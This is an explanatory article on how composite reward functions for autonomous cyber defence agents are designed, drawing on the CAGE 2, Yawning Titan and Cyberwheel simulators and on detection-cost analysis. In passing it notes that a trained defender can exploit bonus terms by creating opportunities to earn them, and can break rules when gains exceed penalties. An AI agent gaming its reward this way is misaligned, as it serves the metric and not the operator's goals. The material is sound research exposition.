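# Composite Reward Functions for Autonomous Cyber Defence Agents

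## What autonomous cyber defence agents do and why their reward matters

An autonomous cyber defence agent is software that observes a computer network and chooses defensive actions without waiting for human approval. Governments, universities and companies study these agents because human analysts struggle to keep up with the number and speed of attacks. Many of the agents learn by trial and error in a simulated network. After each action the simulator returns a number, the reward, and training changes the agent's behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. Network defence has several conflicting aims, so designers usually combine several terms into a composite reward. These terms measure how far the attacker has got, the resources the response uses and how much service legitimate users lose (disruption), and they penalise outcomes that the operator wants to exclude.

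### One alert, four responses

Suppose a monitoring tool raises an alert about an office workstation. The alert may be false. The defender can keep watching, remove the suspicious process, reimage the machine (wipe it and reinstall a known good copy), or isolate it by cutting its network connections.

Watching does no harm if the alert is false, but it gives a real intruder time. In CAGE 2, a simulated factory network that many researchers use as a benchmark, an intruder who has broken into a host needs only one more action to take full administrative control ("root access"). *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes that action as certain to succeed unless the defender removes the intruder first. Removing the process lets the employee keep working, but in CAGE 2 it fails against an intruder who already has root access. Reimaging,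 called Restore in CAGE 2, works even then, but it disrupts whatever the host was doing (*Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, 2025). Isolation stops the intruder from spreading to other machines, but it also cuts off the employee, which is its only effect if the machine is clean.

The best response depends on how likely the infection is and on what the operator cares about. If reimaging carries a penalty of 1 and leaving an intruder in place carries a penalty of 10, reimaging is better whenever the chance of infection exceeds one in ten. If the penalty for reimaging rises to 5, the threshold rises to one in two, even though the alert and the network are the same. With no penalty, the agent has no reason to avoid reimaging. In *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation*, Andrew, Spillard and colleagues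 (2022) penalised their defender for restoring and isolating machines to rule out trivial solutions such as disconnecting every node, although they add that disconnection is sometimes the right answer in a hostile environment.

### The decision process behind the simulators

Researchers usually describe the defender's task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choice. At each time step the network is in some state, which includes the condition of every host and the attacker's position. The defender takes an action, the state changes, and the defender receives a reward. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and the action, not on earlier history. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, stress that everything except the defender is part of the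 environment in this model, including the hosts, the ordinary users and the attacker.

Real and simulated defenders never see the full state. In CAGE 2, the defender reads 52 bits at each step, four for each of 13 hosts. Two of the four record signs that the attacker has scanned or exploited the host, and the other two record the attacker's level of access. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) puts the number of possible hidden states at around 10<sup>39</sup>. The observations are also unreliable. In the paper's model, an attempt to exploit a host only sometimes raises an alarm.

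A decision process with a hidden state is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). An ideal defender would maintain a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state given the defender's past observations and actions. There are too many states to compute this belief exactly, so Le and Stadler approximate it with a sample of hypothetical network states. They run each one forward in the simulator under the defender's last action and discard those that produce a different observation from the one the defender received.

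A policy is the rule by which the defender turns what it has observed into an action. The usual score for a policy is its expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here *r* is the reward at a step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) sets γ to 0.99, so a penalty 100 steps away weighs about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. Simulators also divide time into episodes, often of 100 steps, and reset the network after each one, so a penalty that would fall after the last step is not counted. Hicks and colleagues warn that this biases agents towards short-term wins, which is a poor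 match for intruders who may stay in a network for months or years before they act.

Reinforcement learning methods search for a policy with a high expected return by acting and observing the results. One widely used method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), runs the current policy, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and makes those actions more likely, while limiting how far any one update can move the policy. Nobody shows the agent a correct response, so the reward is its main source of information about what the operator wants. Training takes place in a simulator because the agent has to make many mistakes as it learns.

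Rewards differ in how much of the agent's behaviour they score. A dense reward scores many states and actions, for example with a penalty at every step for each compromised host and a further penalty for each repair. A sparse reward is zero except at a few defined outcomes, such as a step in which the attacker holds no hosts. According to *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026), dense rewards speed up learning but tie the agent to the designer's guesses about what each state and action is worth. Sparse rewards leave more room for strategies the designer did not foresee but generally need more training.

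A defender does not have to learn from the reward. A large language model can choose an action from a text description of the observation, using what it learnt in its original training. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) tested six such models without changing their parameters. In the fullest version, the language model chose every five steps which part of the network to defend, and also chose the defensive action at each step. The simulator computes the reward whichever agent is acting, so researchers can use the return to compare a language model with a trained agent, even though only the trained agent has learnt from the reward. Doppalapudi and colleagues define a common reward of this kind, but their results tables instead give the rates at which the attacker moved to a new host, the attacker achieved its final aim, and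 the attacker's actions failed or hit a decoy.

### Three simulated networks

In these simulations, a blue agent defends the network, a red agent attacks it, and green agents stand in for ordinary users. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) describes the green agents in the CAGE 2 scenario as normal users who set off false alerts. Green agents have a larger role in CAGE 4, a later scenario with a team of blue agents. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) explains that the blue agents in CAGE 4 lose reward when green agents cannot use the network's resources, whether because the red agent damaged a system or because a blue agent blocked the connection. Hicks and colleagues warn that without simulated users, a blue agent may learn to defend well while badly disrupting normal traffic.

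CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) is a series of public challenges from The Technical Cooperation Program, an international defence research partnership. The second challenge runs in a simulator called CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym) and has 13 hosts in three subnets. The first subnet contains five user machines, the second contains three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine, and the third contains three operational hosts and the operational server that the factory depends on. Le and Stadler count 11 hosts because their model leaves out the defender's machine and the user machine where the attack begins. Firewalls force the attacker to work through the subnets in order. It must discover hosts, scan them, exploit a weakness and escalate to root access before it can disrupt the operational server. Kiely and colleagues describe three scripted attackers. B-line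 is given the network layout and takes the shortest route to the server. Meander starts without the layout and tries to take every host in a subnet before moving on. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether the defender can recognise that there is no threat.

The blue agent in CAGE 2 has 145 actions. Sleep and Monitor need no target, and the other eleven types of action (Analyse, Remove, Restore and eight kinds of decoy service) can each target any of the 13 hosts. The agent cannot isolate a host, so it has only three of the four responses to the suspect workstation. The original code also had faults that affected the reward. *CybORG++* (2024), a corrected version, documents that only some kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised host, so scores on the old and new code may not be comparable. Bates and colleagues say the attacker moves first within a step, but Le and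 Stadler say the defender does. The order can determine whether a break-in ever affects the reward if the defender repairs it at once.

Yawning Titan, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), is much more abstract. A network is a graph of nodes with no operating systems or passwords, and the user sets its size. Bates and colleagues used 2 to 50 nodes, and *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) used 10 to 100. Each node has a vulnerability between 0 and 1, and the red agent has a skill level on the same scale. Andrew and colleagues give the attack score as

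$$\text{score} = \frac{100 \times \text{skill}^2}{\text{skill} + (1 - \text{vulnerability})}$$

and an attack succeeds if the score is at least as high as a random number between 0 and 100. An attacker with a skill of 0.5 thus succeeds half the time against a fully vulnerable node, and one time in six against a node with a vulnerability of zero. The blue agent can scan for intrusions, make a node less vulnerable, remove the attacker, reset a node, isolate or reconnect it, and deploy decoy nodes. Experimenters switch on whichever of these they want; Bates and colleagues began with only a scan and a restore. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), which compares several simulators, groups Yawning Titan with those that have a built-in attacker but no interface for training one.

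Cyberwheel comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents*, Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues (2024) objected to earlier simulators in which the agent read the state of the network directly. Cyberwheel's blue agent instead reads alerts from simulated detectors, which can miss an attack, add noise or raise a false alarm. The red agent follows a script built from catalogued real attack techniques. It finds hosts, scans their ports, gathers information, moves to other hosts, raises its privileges and then does damage, for instance by encrypting a machine or stopping a service. The size of the network and the blue agent's actions vary by experiment. Mukherjee and colleagues used 15 hosts and let the blue agent only place a decoy, remove a decoy or do nothing. Doppalapudi and colleagues used up to 1,010 hosts and allowed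 decoys, isolation or no action.

### Three jobs for one formula

Designers often use one reward formula to specify what the operator wants, to train the agent, and to rank finished agents. To specify what the operator wants, the formula must express, among other things, how much lost service is acceptable to evict an intruder. To train the agent, it must provide feedback often enough for the agent to tell useful actions from useless ones. To rank agents, it must be the same for every agent, and the score it produces must rise only when the defence improves.

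CAGE 2 used one formula both to reward agents in training and to compare them afterwards. Kiely and colleagues present it as a reflection of the defender's goal. They ran 16 submitted agents for 1,000 episodes at each combination of attacker and episode length and compared the total rewards. They write that an agent that consistently obtains more reward has learnt a more effective policy. That is true only so far as the formula captures what the operator wants. Ten restorations carry the same total penalty as one interruption of the operational server, so two defenders with similar totals may have affected the factory very differently.

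A reward that is changed to alter an agent's behaviour may no longer serve its other purposes, such as recording the operator's costs and measuring performance. Mukherjee and colleagues asked a language model for rewards that would make a Cyberwheel defender more proactive, and one proposal replaced a penalty of 20 for placing a decoy with a bonus of 20. The new number may train the agent well, but it would misrepresent the operator's costs, because decoys had not become any cheaper. Returns under the old and new formulas also cannot be compared directly. Bates and colleagues met this problem when they trained Yawning Titan agents on five different rewards, and they scored all of them on a separate count of compromised hosts. Hicks and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. They argue that average reward shows how well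 an agent has optimised that reward, but not whether the designers modelled the task correctly.

### How close the agents are to real networks

Most of the evidence still comes from simulators. Hicks and colleagues, who drew on a November 2025 workshop with 25 specialists, divide the gap between simulators and real systems into two parts. The first is how faithfully the simulator reproduces hosts, users and attackers. The second is how well the observations, actions, time steps and reward represent the actual job. Even a perfect replica of the network would not fix flaws in the second. They describe one attempt, in Dstl's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, to move an agent from the PrimAITE simulator to PalisAIDE, a system of virtual machines and physical hardware. It had some success but took a great deal of engineering. Cyberwheel's developers listed real networks as future work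 in 2024, and *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) still describes Cyberwheel's results as tied to specific scenarios and detector assumptions.

Tests of cyber defence agents are growing in scale faster than in realism. On the 1,010-host network of Doppalapudi and colleagues, the reinforcement learning defender let the attacker carry out its final, damaging action in 15.2 per cent of steps, while the best language model allowed it in none. But the test covered only 20 episodes, with one random seed and a scripted attacker, so it provides little evidence of how either defender would perform against an attacker who adapts.

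The reward is also harder to calculate on a live network. The penalty in CAGE 2 depends on how many hosts the attacker actually controls. The exact number is available in the simulator, but an operator has to infer it from alerts.

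## How detection, response cost, disruption and safety are measured

### Detection

An operator who has to infer compromises from alerts needs to know how often the alerts are right. The usual measures divide a detector's work into checks. A check is a single yes-or-no judgement, for example whether a given host is compromised at a given moment. An alarm on a compromised host is a true positive (TP), and an alarm on a clean host is a false positive (FP). Silence is a false negative (FN) if the host is compromised and a true negative (TN) if it is clean. Three ratios follow from these counts:

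$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

The true positive rate is the share of real compromises that the detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of clean checks that trigger an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms triggered by real compromises.

Suppose a detector makes 100,000 checks, 100 of them on compromised hosts. It catches 95 per cent of the compromises and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the clean checks. That gives 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so precision is 95 out of 1,094, or 8.7 per cent. Accuracy, the share of all checks that the detector gets right, does not show that most of the alarms are false. This detector is 99.0 per cent accurate, but one that never raised an alarm would be 99.9 per cent accurate.

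Precision is low because compromises are rare, not because the detector is unusually bad. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument with a hypothetical system that produces a million audit records a day, of which 20 belong to attacks. Even if the detector catches every attack and raises a false alarm on only one clean record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. In the example above, catching all 100 compromises would raise precision only to 9.1 per cent, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 49 per cent.

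Attacks are far more common in simulators than on real networks. In the Yawning Titan experiments of Bates and colleagues, the attacker launched an attack in 90 per cent of steps and never failed. If half of all checks concerned real compromises, the same detector from the example would have a precision of 99 per cent. A defender that learns to act on alerts in those conditions may trust them far too much on a real network, where most alerts are false. CAGE 2 reduces this problem by including false alerts and an inactive attacker, but an intruder is still active in most of its test episodes.

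Detection delay is the time between a compromise and the first alarm about it. In CAGE 2, a delay of a single step can give the attacker root access and leave Restore as the only remedy. Average delay needs to be reported with the true positive rate because it leaves out intrusions that the detector never finds. A detector that finds half of all intrusions after one minute and misses the rest has an average delay of one minute. If it also found the other half after an hour, it would be a better detector, but its average delay would rise to about 30 minutes.

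Precision is much easier to measure on a live network than the true positive rate. Operators can estimate precision by investigating alarms, but the true positive rate also depends on how many intrusions the detector missed, which nobody knows. Testers can estimate it by staging attacks, but the estimate only covers the kinds of attack they stage.

None of these ratios shows whether a detector is worth having, because that depends on what each kind of error costs. Gaffney and Ulvila (2001), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detectors*, proposed comparing detectors by expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that a check concerns a real compromise, α the false positive rate and β the share of compromises that the detector misses. Let *C* be the cost of leaving a real compromise alone, divided by the cost of responding to a false alarm. If the operator always chooses the cheaper course, the expected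 cost of a check is

$$\min\{C\beta p,\ (1-\alpha)(1-p)\} + \min\{C(1-\beta)p,\ \alpha(1-p)\}$$

The left-hand term covers checks in which the detector raises no alarm, and the right-hand term covers checks in which it does. In each pair of braces, the first quantity is the cost of not responding and the second is the cost of responding.

If a missed compromise costs 100 times as much as a needless response, the detector in the example reduces the total cost over 100,000 checks from 10,000 units to 1,499, with 500 from the five missed compromises and 999 from the false alarms. But if a missed compromise costs only five times as much, responding to the alarms costs 1,024 units in total and ignoring them costs 500, so the detector has no value. Responding and ignoring cost the same when *C* is about 10.5. The defender in the earlier reimaging example, who reimages when the chance of infection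 exceeds one in ten, would also ignore these alarms, because only 8.7 per cent of them are correct.

The method depends on *p* and *C*, and operators rarely know either with much confidence. It also treats every check as a separate decision, but an intrusion unfolds over many steps. The harm from missing it at one step depends on whether the defender will get another chance to catch it before it does damage.

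### Scoring compromise instead of detection

Many simulators have no detection term in the reward. One reason is that a trained defender does not usually output a judgement about whether a host is compromised. It takes actions, such as restoring a machine or placing a decoy, so there is no judgement to score as right or wrong. A decoy can also waste an attacker's time without anyone having detected the attacker first. The simulator already holds the true state of every host, so designers can score the attacker's progress, the outcome they care about, more directly.

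*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that in CAGE 2 the defender loses reward at every step for each machine on which the attacker has administrator access. It loses none for machines where the attacker has only ordinary user access. The formula in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) also subtracts one from the number of compromised hosts, apparently to exclude the machine where the attack begins, which the defender cannot restore.

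In Cyberwheel, Doppalapudi and colleagues penalise the defender for successful attacker actions instead of compromised machines. The penalty applies in the step when an action succeeds, and it grows with the stage of the attack. It is 1 for a ping sweep, which searches for live hosts, and 50 for the final damaging action. If an attacker takes over a server and then waits, the CAGE 2 defender keeps losing reward at every step, while the Cyberwheel defender loses nothing more until the attacker acts again.

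A third option is to score the share of the network that remains clean. *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2024) used this reward in Yawning Titan, so a defender could earn at most 1 per step and 100 per episode. The scores are easy to read but hard to compare between networks of different sizes. Policies trained on 10-node networks averaged 93.8 on networks of that size and 96.3 on 20-node networks. Despite the higher score, the 20-node networks had slightly more compromised nodes at any one time, about 0.74 on average against 0.62.

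All of these measures depend on information a real operator would not have. Cyberwheel's defender receives the current alerts for each host, a fading record of past alerts and an estimate of the attack's stage, but the simulator computes the reward from what the attacker actually achieved. The code also applies a scale factor when the defender acts outside the attacker's subnet, which requires knowing the attacker's true position. This helps training because the defender receives correct feedback on decisions it made from poor evidence. Symes Thompson and colleagues gave the defender itself the true status of every node, so it has to decide where to act but never has to work out whether a node is compromised.

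The ground truth score of Bates and colleagues needs still more information, since it includes compromises that the defender repairs before the step ends. They note that nobody could compute it on a production network, and they recommend it for designing and testing rewards, not as a signal for a deployed agent. If an operator counted alarms instead, the earlier example would give a count of 1,094 when there were 100 compromises, and the five that the detector missed would carry no penalty.

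Even with full access to the simulator, a measure of success can overstate what the defender achieved. Doppalapudi and colleagues report a "defence rate", the share of steps in which the attacker's action fails or hits a decoy. They warn that it includes failures the defender did not cause, and treat it only as a supporting indicator. Their results support this caution. On the 1,010-host network, they replaced the trained agent that chose which subnet to defend with a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, and kept the trained agent that chose the actions. The attacker then moved to a new host in 11.75 per cent of steps instead of 17.95, and carried out its final action in 9.25 per cent instead of 15.20. The defence rate fell from 50 per cent to 25, even though both of these changes were improvements.

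### Response cost

The usual division of costs comes from *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2002), which predates these simulators and separates three kinds. Damage cost is the harm an attack does if nothing stops it. Response cost is what it takes to act on an alarm, including staff time and computing resources. Operational cost is the cost of the monitoring itself, which depends on what the detector has to examine. For example, statistics over many connections take more computation than a feature available from the first packet of a connection. Under this scheme, a defender should not respond to an attack if the response cost would exceed the damage cost.

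In a composite reward, penalties for attacker progress represent damage cost, and penalties for defensive actions represent response cost. Operational cost is usually missing. For example, Yawning Titan does not penalise network scans, and CAGE 2 does not penalise monitoring. These actions still carry an indirect penalty, because the defender can take only one action per step and could have used that step for repair.

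The omission matters more when the defender is a large language model. The best defender that Doppalapudi and colleagues tested used a 70-billion-parameter model running on a data-centre graphics processor. It made 120 decisions in a 100-step episode, counting choices of both subnet and action. Their reward has no term for this computation, so it cannot show whether the improvement over a much smaller trained network justified the extra computation.

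Response costs can be immediate or recurring. Reimaging a machine has a mostly immediate cost, since the work ends when the machine is running again. Isolation also has a recurring cost, because the machine is unavailable for as long as it stays disconnected. In Cyberwheel, isolating a host has an immediate cost of 1 and a recurring cost of 0.1 per step. A decoy has only the recurring cost of 0.1 per step. The total recurring cost is capped at 1.5 per step, which the defender reaches with 15 isolated hosts or decoys. Additional ones don't increase the recurring cost, even though the largest network has over a thousand hosts.

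Staff time is often the largest response cost, and an operator can measure it from work logs. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each of the 999 false alarms in the earlier example, they take about 167 hours. An autonomous defender may save most of that time, but it can also create work. Someone may have to reinstall an employee's software after a reimage, or review the agent's decisions the next day. The published rewards for CAGE 2, Yawning Titan and Cyberwheel have no term for either task.

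The values that do appear have little evidence behind them. Bates and colleagues describe the Yawning Titan values as arbitrary and found no clear justification for their size. In their own simplified version, they set the penalty for a decoy action at 0.25, half the penalty for restoring a node, reasoning that wiping a node is more disruptive than briefly disturbing one of its services. That is a good reason for a smaller penalty, but it does not explain why the penalty should be half as large. They also changed the value of doing nothing from a bonus of 0.5 to a penalty of 0.1.

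Response costs vary even within Yawning Titan, which includes a separate environment modelled on earlier published work. Dstl's documentation for that environment, *yawning_titan.envs.specific.nsa_node_def*, gives a default cost of 10 for isolating a node and 5 for patching one. Isolation therefore costs twice as much as patching there, whereas in the reward that Bates and colleagues describe it costs ten times as much as restoring a node.

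### Disruption

Downtime, or how long a service is unavailable, is the simplest measure of disruption. Operators can record it with ordinary monitoring tools, without knowing anything about the attacker. CAGE 2 approximates it through the penalty for restoring a machine. Mujtaba and colleagues explain that restoration causes one step of service disruption, and the defender loses 1 whichever machine it restores, whether an idle workstation or the operational server. The defender loses 10 if the attacker disrupts that server, even though the two outages may affect the factory in much the same way.

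Mujtaba and colleagues note that a defender can keep a host online by removing a malicious process, although it must first monitor the host to identify that process. The defender can also leave a compromised machine running to avoid disrupting its users, but the attacker may then steal data from it. Because a measure of downtime alone would favour that choice, Mujtaba and colleagues score confidentiality, integrity and availability separately from the reward.

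Downtime also does not reflect how many people needed the service. Ten minutes without a busy file server counts the same as ten minutes without an unused laptop. Blocked user traffic, the number of legitimate connections that fail, is closer to what users experience. CAGE 4 measures disruption this way, using green agents to simulate users. The result depends on how realistic these agents are, since interrupting a service they rarely request will appear to cause little disruption. On a real network, failed connections are easy to count but harder to interpret, because some are the attacker's and the defence is meant to block them.

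Some designers measure disruption by the number of hosts that the defender isolates. Dstl's Yawning Titan environment has an option, off by default, to penalise the defender at every step according to how many nodes are isolated. Without it, the defender is penalised no more for leaving a node disconnected for 500 steps than for five. Doppalapudi and colleagues instead impose a penalty of 10 for isolating a host that is not compromised. This discourages mistakes but doesn't capture all lost service. An employee also loses access when the defender isolates a compromised workstation, but the reward subtracts only the small action costs. The penalty also depends on knowing which hosts are clean. The simulator provides this information exactly, but on a live network it might arrive days later, after an investigation, or not at all.

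In *Causally aware reinforcement learning agents for autonomous cyber defence*, Purves, Kyriakopoulos and colleagues (2024) proposed a "High Value Target" reward, which aims to avoid disrupting high-value nodes. Working in Yawning Titan, they compared a defender that used a modified form of PPO and a causal model of the rewards with one that learnt without any model and one whose model was an ordinary neural network. They report that, with the new reward, the number of isolated nodes improved by 17 per cent against the defender without a model and by 18 per cent against the one with a neural network. The number of games won by the defender improved by 40 and 17 per cent respectively.

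The results suggest that a defender can isolate fewer nodes without losing more games. They are weaker evidence about the reward itself, because the agents being compared learn in different ways, and some or all of the improvement may come from the causal model. The number of isolated nodes also leaves out which nodes they were and whether anyone was using them. Bates and colleagues add that the study compared two versions of the reward but did not examine worst-case results, the reliability of training, the order in which attacker and defender act, or the effect of network size. A more direct test would be to train the same agent with and without the protection for high-value nodes and report those nodes' downtime.

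### Safety

Safety terms cover outcomes that the operator wants to rule out, rather than drawbacks the operator will accept for a good enough reason. They concern forbidden actions, critical assets and irreversible steps.

Forbidden actions are the easiest of these to measure. The operator writes the rules and has a log of everything the defender did, so counting violations requires no knowledge of the attacker. A reward can include a safety penalty for each violation, but the defender may still break a rule when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. The alternative is to remove the action from the defender's choices. Symes Thompson and colleagues describe action masks, which mark the actions available at each step. They did not use masks in their experiments but suggest that a real network might need them where the defender has no access to certain nodes. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense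 using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proposes a stricter scheme, which builds a causal model from records of past activity, converts it into a graph of admissible responses, and lets the defender choose only from that graph. Any such restriction can block the right action, and a new kind of attack may call for a response that does not appear in the records.

The operator has to decide in advance which assets are critical. CAGE 2 sets penalties by type of machine, and penalises a compromised server ten times as heavily as an ordinary host. Other designs identify individual nodes. Symes Thompson and colleagues report that Collyer and colleagues, in earlier work with Yawning Titan, gave the defender a bonus of 100 for lasting until the final step and a penalty of 100 for losing a high-value node, which also ended the episode. Users of the current software have to choose such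 values themselves, because the rewards for losing the game and for reaching the last step are both zero by default in Dstl's *Source code for yawning_titan.game_modes.components.rewards*.

Cyberwheel instead gives the defender a bonus of 25 for protecting a critical asset. A bonus like this needs a rule for what counts as protection, because an asset that nobody attacked is also unharmed. A penalty for losing an asset avoids this problem because the loss is a definite event.

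Irreversible actions receive the least attention. Simulators reset the network after every episode, so no mistake has lasting consequences. Restoring a machine in CAGE 2 brings a penalty of 1 and a one-step interruption, but wiping a real machine to restore it may also destroy unsaved work and the evidence investigators need to learn how the intruder got in. In Yawning Titan, the defender can reconnect an isolated node without penalty, but in the Cyberwheel experiments of Doppalapudi and colleagues, the defender could not reconnect a host it had isolated by mistake.

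Averages are a poor way to report these events because the worst ones should be rare. If a defender takes a forbidden action in one episode in a thousand, a test of 20 episodes has a 98 per cent chance of missing it.

### Published values in three simulators

The table below lists the reward values for CAGE 2 (Foley and colleagues), Yawning Titan (Bates and colleagues) and the 2026 Cyberwheel experiments (Doppalapudi and colleagues). Penalties have a minus sign. Lateral movement means spreading from one host to another, and privilege escalation means gaining fuller control of a host. The Yawning Titan column covers only one reward function, and Bates and colleagues left out some of its more detailed rules. Dstl provides four built-in reward functions for Yawning Titan and invites users to write their own.

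| Term | CAGE 2 | Yawning Titan | Cyberwheel (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | None | None | +10 for catching the attacker |
| Attacker progress | At each step, −0.1 per host and −1 per server under the attacker's administrator control | −1 per compromised node, once more than 30% of nodes are compromised | −1 ping sweep, −2 port scan, −5 discovery, −10 lateral movement, −20 privilege escalation, −50 final impact |
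| Defensive success | None | +4 × the reduction in vulnerability | +15 for diverting the attacker into a decoy or blocking lateral movement |
| Immediate action cost | −1 restore | −0.5 reduce vulnerability, −0.5 make node safe, −1 restore, −8 add deceptive node, −10 isolate, 0 scan or reconnect, +0.5 do nothing | −1 isolate, 0 place decoy |
| Recurring action cost | None | None | −0.1 for isolation, −0.1 for a decoy, capped at −1.5 per step |
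| Disruption | −10 when the attacker disrupts the operational server | None | −10 for isolating a clean host |
| Critical assets | Larger penalties for servers, as above | None | +25 for protecting a critical asset |
| Staff time | None | None | None |
| Forbidden or irreversible actions | None | None | None |

CAGE 2 penalises the fewest defensive actions. Restoring a machine is the only one with a penalty, so placing decoys and removing processes just use up a step. The reward has no separate term for service that users lose because of the defender, so the restore penalty has to cover both the work of reimaging and the interruption it causes.

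Yawning Titan has a more detailed set of penalties for actions, but its reward reflects less of the network's state. Under the terms in the table, an attacker can hold any three nodes out of ten without the defender being penalised. The closest term to a measure of disruption is the penalty of 10 for isolating a node, which is the same whether the node is clean or compromised.

Cyberwheel covers the most terms and is the only one of the three with a reward for detection. Its main omission is a penalty for continued compromise, when the attacker keeps control of a host between successful actions. Its extra terms also add values that need to be justified. None of the values in the table has a unit such as money, staff hours or minutes of lost service, so an operator cannot check them against the organisation's own records.

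## Combining the terms into one number

### The weighted sum and its exchange rates

The values in the table have no common unit, but a designer who adds them together treats them as if they did. The usual method is a weighted sum, in which the designer multiplies each term by a weight and adds the results:

$$r_t = -(w_1 c_{1,t} + w_2 c_{2,t} + \dots + w_n c_{n,t})$$

Here $c_{i,t}$ is the amount of harm or cost of kind *i* at step *t*, and $w_i$ is its weight. Benefits enter with the opposite sign. The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate, because one unit of kind *i* lowers the reward by as much as $w_i/w_j$ units of kind *j*. Only these ratios affect which policy is best, since doubling every weight doubles every policy's return and so keeps their ranking the same.

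Mujtaba and colleagues write the CAGE 2 reward as a sum of this kind. In simpler symbols, it is

$$r_t = -0.1H_t - S_t - B_t - 10I_t$$

where *H* is the number of ordinary hosts the attacker controls (leaving out the one where the attack begins), *S* is the number of servers the attacker controls, *B* is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and *I* is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server, which CybORG calls an impact. One restoration costs as much as ten steps with one compromised user host, or one step with one compromised server. One impact costs as much as ten restorations, or 100 steps with one compromised user host. An operator who accepted these rates would wipe nine machines to prevent a single impact, but would refuse to wipe eleven.

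A harm that the designer leaves out of the reward has a weight of zero. Mujtaba and colleagues added a database server, a web server and an authentication server to CAGE 2 and deliberately excluded all three from the reward. A defender trained on that reward had no direct incentive to protect these servers, which let the researchers study how reward and other priorities diverge.

The weights set the penalty for one unit of each harm, but the defender's decision also depends on how many units an action prevents. Restoring a user host incurs a penalty of 1 and avoids a penalty of 0.1 per step, so on these two terms alone it raises the total reward only if the host would otherwise stay compromised for more than ten steps. It therefore never raises the total in the last ten steps of an episode. It may not do so earlier either, because the attacker can return from the starting machine. If the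 attacker needs only an exploit and an escalation to regain control, the restoration might avoid just two steps of penalties, a total of 0.2.

Discounting makes long-lasting harms cheaper relative to immediate ones. With a discount factor γ, a user host that stays compromised for *n* steps costs

$$0.1 \times \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.99, the value that Mujtaba and colleagues used, a host must stay compromised for 11 steps before its discounted penalties add up to more than the penalty for a restoration. At γ = 0.9, the total never reaches the restoration penalty of 1, however long the compromise lasts, so the host penalty alone can never justify a restoration. Discounting also reduces the penalty for an impact 69 steps away from 10 to about 5 at γ = 0.99, so preventing that impact is worth five restorations now instead of ten.

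Spread has the opposite effect. If an attacker on a neglected workstation takes over a server after four steps, the accumulated penalty reaches 1.5 in the fifth step, and every later impact adds 10. Most of the value of restoring a host early may come from preventing attacks elsewhere. The small penalty for a user host does not reflect that value, so the defender has to learn it from experience.

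The length of a step also affects the exchange rates. Suppose a simulator's designers halve the time that each step represents but keep the same weights. An hour of compromise then covers twice as many steps and incurs twice the penalty, while the penalty for a restoration is still 1, so the exchange rate between them doubles.

### Deciding whether to isolate a host

The values in the Cyberwheel reward of Doppalapudi and colleagues imply a level of confidence that the defender should have before it isolates a suspicious host. Let *p* be the probability that the host is compromised. Assume that an attacker on the host is about to move to another machine, and that isolation would stop the move. The reward for each combination is then:

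| Action | Host is compromised | Host is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate | +15 − 1 = +14 | −10 − 1 = −11 |
| Leave connected | −10 | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that the host is compromised, isolating it has an expected reward of 14*p* − 11(1 − *p*), or 25*p* − 11. Leaving it connected has an expected reward of −10*p*. Isolation is better when 35*p* is greater than 11, or when *p* is above about 31 per cent.

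The reward counts a blocked move twice, since the defender avoids a loss of 10 and also receives a bonus of 15. Without the bonus, isolation is better when 20*p* is greater than 11, so the threshold rises to 55 per cent. The bonus is meant to encourage useful actions, but it also makes the defender willing to isolate hosts that are probably clean. The defender can also exploit bonuses by creating opportunities to earn them.

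More generally, let *c* be the cost of isolation, *D* the disruption penalty for isolating a clean host, *L* the loss that isolation avoids and *B* the bonus. The threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{c + D}{B + L + D}$$

The next table varies the disruption penalty and keeps the other values the same.

| Disruption penalty | Threshold with the bonus | Threshold without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 10% |
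| 5 | 20% | 40% |
| 10 (published value) | 31% | 55% |
| 20 | 47% | 70% |
| 50 | 68% | 85% |

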